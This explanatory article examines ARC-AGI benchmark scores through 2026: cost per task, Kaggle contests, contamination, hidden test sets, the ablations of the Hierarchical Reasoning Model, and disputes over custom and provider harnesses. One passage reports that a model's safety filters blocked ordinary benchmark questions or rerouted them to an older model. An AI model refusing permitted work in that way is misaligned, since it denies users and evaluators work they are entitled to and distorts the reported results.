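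ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort but left the result off its leaderboard. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, mostly because it timed out or failed to respond on the others, and it got 82% of those 37 right. Counting the 63 missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%, lower than at low effort. Ignoring them would be far too generous, because the 37 tasks were easier than the rest. Early answers were right more often than later ones, and lower-compute models also tended to fail the tasks that o3 didn't answer. At medium effort, o3 returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

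High effort was often wasteful as well. On tasks that both settings solved, it consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer.

### Score against cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This follows from Chollet's definition, but it also has a practical use. Developers can raise their scores by paying for more samples, and the chart shows that extra spending. The lines joining one model's results at different reasoning levels typically flatten out as thinking time increases. Kamradt's September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra also gives the cost of ARC Prize's run in the same line as the score.

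Two cases from late 2025 show why it helps to chart cost alongside score. The start-up Poetiq built software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. According to Chollet and colleagues, this raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. They also describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved using 96 reasoning tokens, while Google's Deep Think version used 138,000. A chart of scores alone would show the same result for both on that puzzle.

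Cost is a rough measure of efficiency, as the o3 estimates showed. A price depends on the seller's margin and the hardware market, and it leaves out what the developer spent on training. ARC Prize called cost "a solid starting point" but said the industry would have to work out a better measure.

Even allowing for this, costs have fallen sharply. In April 2025 the released version of o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.52 a task. By early December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task, about 13 times o3's score for slightly less money. Later that month Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq's score was on public tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the 54%.

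A small model has matched o3-preview's record on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 87.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. o3-preview needed 1,024 samples per task to reach that score.

### Competitions on a fixed budget

ARC Prize's annual contests cap cost. They run on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, where every entry gets the same hardware and no internet access. The lack of internet access rules out commercial models such as GPT or Claude, which run only on their owners' servers.

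In 2024, each entry could use one graphics processor for 12 hours to attempt 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Chollet and colleagues value that computing at about $10. The ARChitects won with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code.

Both teams used test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. The ARChitects started with a language model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each new puzzle, they trained it briefly on that puzzle's demonstration pairs and altered copies of them, then had it generate the answer. They favoured whichever candidate answer stayed the same when they altered the puzzle. No system that generated its answers directly without test-time training scored above 11%.

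The best entries under the spending cap scored about as well as Berman's 53.6% on the public leaderboard, which allowed 1,000 times as much spending. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that beating ARC-AGI might not require massive compute. The evidence was weak, because the capped and public entries used different methods and o3 outscored both within weeks. Chollet and colleagues turned out to be right, but on a later benchmark.

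The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model built for these puzzles, gives the limits as four graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes each. ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50, or roughly 20 cents a task. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. Its two members, NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters. They built on the ARChitects' method, trained heavily on artificial puzzles, and added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

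Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper prize for that model. It has only 7 million parameters and drafts an answer, then revises it up to 16 times. By itself it scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the released o3 had scored in April.

In 2026 the cap stopped being much of an obstacle. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%, sharing a $150,000 bonus. Their methods included symbolic reasoning and adapting to each puzzle during the test. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed that prize to the top score, whatever it was, because this was the benchmark's last year on Kaggle. Tufa Labs won a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but that contest's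 $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

The ARC Prize leaderboard still listed the Kaggle budget as $50 in July 2026, this time for 120 tasks. If that limit applied to the final scoring, Chen's system cost at most about 42 cents a task. It came within five points of GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%, but Chen had built it for this kind of puzzle, whereas Astra is a general model. The result shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 does not require expensive computing, but much of the understanding may have come from the developer. Kamradt raised the same objection to the old Atari benchmarks.

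### Kamradt and his co-authors on the pace of progress

In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that progress toward AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024 because models were getting bigger without getting more general. In December 2024, ARC Prize said that progress was "no longer stalled" but that AGI still needed new ideas.

Kamradt also put his name to a fuller assessment in January 2026. In it, Chollet and colleagues rank the arrival of reasoning models alongside that of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They argue that such models can reliably automate a field if the training data covers it well and there is some way to check the answers. They expected steady progress over the next 12 to 24 months, but thought existing technology would take another five to ten years to spread, even within business. Most of this first appeared a month earlier in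 Knoop's own post, much of it in the first person, so it is better evidence of what Kamradt was willing to sign than of how he would have put it himself.

They also believed that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so cheaply would take "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had done it on Kaggle's hardware. Perhaps those teams found the new ideas, since they did more than run a bigger model, but the report gave little reason to expect them so soon.

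The same report described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as firmly science fiction. That claim looked too confident by the end of the year, after AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

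## Which scores count: hidden tests, verification and harnesses

A score can mislead even when it is reported with its cost. The system may have been trained on the tasks, or the software around the model may have contributed to the result. ARC Prize has handled the first problem with unpublished tasks since 2024. The second became a public dispute in 2026, after OpenAI nearly tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings.

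### What the hidden tasks guard against

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because language models train on code from GitHub, where the public ARC-AGI tasks and their solutions are posted. Overfitting means tuning a system to known tasks, so that its score overstates how well it does on new ones. This can happen without any training data, since a programmer can keep adding rules until the program solves the known tasks.

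Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, may be a case of the second kind. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that it scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on hidden ones. Icecuber searches through combinations of hand-written operations, so it could not have absorbed answers from the web. The gap must have arisen because its author had tuned it to the public tasks or because those tasks were easier. ARC Prize found some evidence that they were easier.

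The foundation divides its tasks into three kinds of set:

- The public set is open to everyone, for learning the format and for practice. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks.
- The semi-private set is unpublished, which guards against overfitting and against contamination from the web. But testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, where they could leak. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 of these.
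- The private set, another 100 tasks, guards against that leak too, because ARC Prize uses it only on competition entries that run offline.

In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues set a ten-point limit on the gap between public and semi-private scores. With only 100 hidden tasks, the limit could hardly be much stricter, because a system that truly solves half of both sets would exceed it by luck about one time in 14. They did not enforce it firmly. The second-placed entry on the report's public leaderboard, by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, scored 62.8% on public tasks and 47.5% on semi-private ones.

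ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now sets limits of ten points for ARC-AGI-1, three for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. Three points on ARC-AGI-2 is fewer than four of the 120 hidden tasks, so an honest entry could easily fail. For ARC-AGI-3, the policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but the benchmark's paper describes them as easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones fit the paper's description better. If the paper is right, a higher public score is normal, rather than the possible sign of overfitting it would be under the policy's description.

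### Contamination without a leak

Comparing results on public and hidden tasks works only if practice on the public tasks does little to improve performance on the hidden ones. By late 2025 ARC Prize doubted that this still held. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI assigns those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours.

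In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They could not tell whether Google had included the data deliberately or how much it had raised the score. The colour names are strong evidence that the model was trained on public ARC material, but no evidence that its training included the hidden tasks.

It may not have needed to. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles have new rules but belong to the same general family, so a model with that much practice would have little left to work out. Its public and hidden scores would rise together, so the ten-point rule would not detect this kind of training.

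ARC-AGI-3 is meant to make such practice less useful. It has only 25 public games, compared with 55 semi-private and 55 private ones, and the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

### Verified scores and the companies being tested

On 4 November 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme that recognises only scores ARC Prize has measured itself on hidden tasks. Companies and start-ups had been measuring their own ARC-AGI scores with different tasks and prompts and announcing the results, sometimes to raise money. The programme also brought in a panel of academics to review the testing method. One member is Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that humans have general intelligence.

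In the same announcement, the foundation welcomed donations from five AI labs, so it takes money from companies whose models it grades. Under its policy, donors have no say over testing or publication, and staff with a stake in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. The academics review the policy as a whole but do not check individual results. Outsiders can check some of the work because ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of ARC-AGI-3 runs.

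The policy also requires companies to keep no copy of the hidden tasks. In June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic made every user agree to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. Storing prompts is not the same as training on them, but ARC Prize would have had no way to check what happened to the copies. The refusal left the public without a verified score for a leading model when it came out. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3.

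Testers who went ahead also found that Anthropic's safety filters blocked some prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when the testers counted them as failures.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC Prize's most thorough check of an outside claim was of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and credited a brain-inspired design, in which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating a shared internal state. Posts about the paper drew more than four million views on X.

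ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at $1.48 a task, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 was on the high side but within the limit. ARC Prize thought a badly overfit model might have fallen to 10% or less.

The score was mostly real, but a hidden test could not show where it came from. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led a series of ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much the score depends on it.

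The hierarchy mattered little. Schürholt's team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which came within about five points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which might explain part of the gap.

HRM's score depended on an outer loop that Sapient's paper had barely described. The model drafts an answer, then either stops or feeds the draft back in for another pass. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

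Another experiment tested how much HRM learned from other puzzles. Sapient had trained it on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 on which it would be tested, but never on the test answers. HRM still scored 31% when trained on those 400 alone. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the particular puzzles in the test, similar to the ARChitects' test-time training. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code number it learned in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on.

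*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other studies that reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy. One introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which kept HRM's loop but dropped its two modules, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with about a quarter of the parameters.

### The rule against custom harnesses

A harness passes frames and actions back and forth, manages the model's memory, and can contain advice, tools or whole strategies.

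When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the foundation barred harnesses built for the benchmark from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model rather than the engineers. To show how far a harness could go, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying a human player's moves, which is a good reason to ignore scores on those games.

The foundation's other evidence, from the Duke University harness, is weaker. The harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, but neither is among the three games that the paper says the harness builders had worked with. The harness therefore succeeded on one game it was not built for and failed on another, which shows that custom harnesses are unreliable on new games but that their gains can transfer.

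Without such help, frontier models scored below 1%. The paper's April version reports scores between 0.1% and 0.5% for the four tested at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation reviewed 160 recorded runs and found models mistaking the games for Tetris or Breakout, or completing a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. It applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

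ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* then announced a score of 1.5% and a change to the standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July and, as The Algorithmic Bridge notes, was the first verified frontier model to finish a whole game. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

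### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July OpenAI published its explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames, and some levels take more moves than that.

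OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

In its May analysis, the foundation treated the failure to carry lessons from one level to the next as a fault of the models. Given this, the harness may have caused some of that failure, at least for OpenAI's models.

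The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were still off limits, but general settings that any customer could use were acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but would accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet did not quite say so, but his rule implies it, because the official test had left out settings that he now considered fair.

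However, The Decoder's headline comparison does not work, because OpenAI's 38.3% is from the 25 public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's only verified score on the hidden games was still 7.78%.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The foundation's answer was to report two results. The Standard harness is the same minimal setup for every company, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses a company's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long histories. In his September post for ARC Prize, Kamradt gave GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games under both, at six levels of reasoning effort. Costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars:

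| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

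ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, but the gap between the two harnesses is far too large to be noise. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit still in the foundation's testing policy.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. She also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, to say that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

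Constantin is right about the comparison, but her headline goes too far. In the Standard harness, changing the model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter let Astra use what it had worked out, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had much the same help from retained reasoning and compaction and scored far lower. It reached only 38.3%, on games that the benchmark's paper describes as easier.

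Kamradt argued that the Standard harness shows how models compare through one interface, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. He added that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for comparing Astra with people. Human testers had no notepad, but they did not forget their reasoning after every move, so the Standard harness imposes a handicap that no person faced. The Standard harness is also less neutral between companies than a shared interface suggests, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is discarded. Its main advantage is continuity, since the scores from before September came from that kind of setup, although the prompt has changed since then.

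Kamradt's comparison with people comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline counts only people who finished the level, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

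Kamradt also described a third setup, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Kamradt attributed those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no similar tools.

### Scores at the end of 2026

By late November, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

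The results page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column without identifying the harness, although the foundation's policy is to label every result. It shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which came from the older setup. A reader who compares scores in that column makes the same comparison Constantin criticised.

Many cheaper models still score very low on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.
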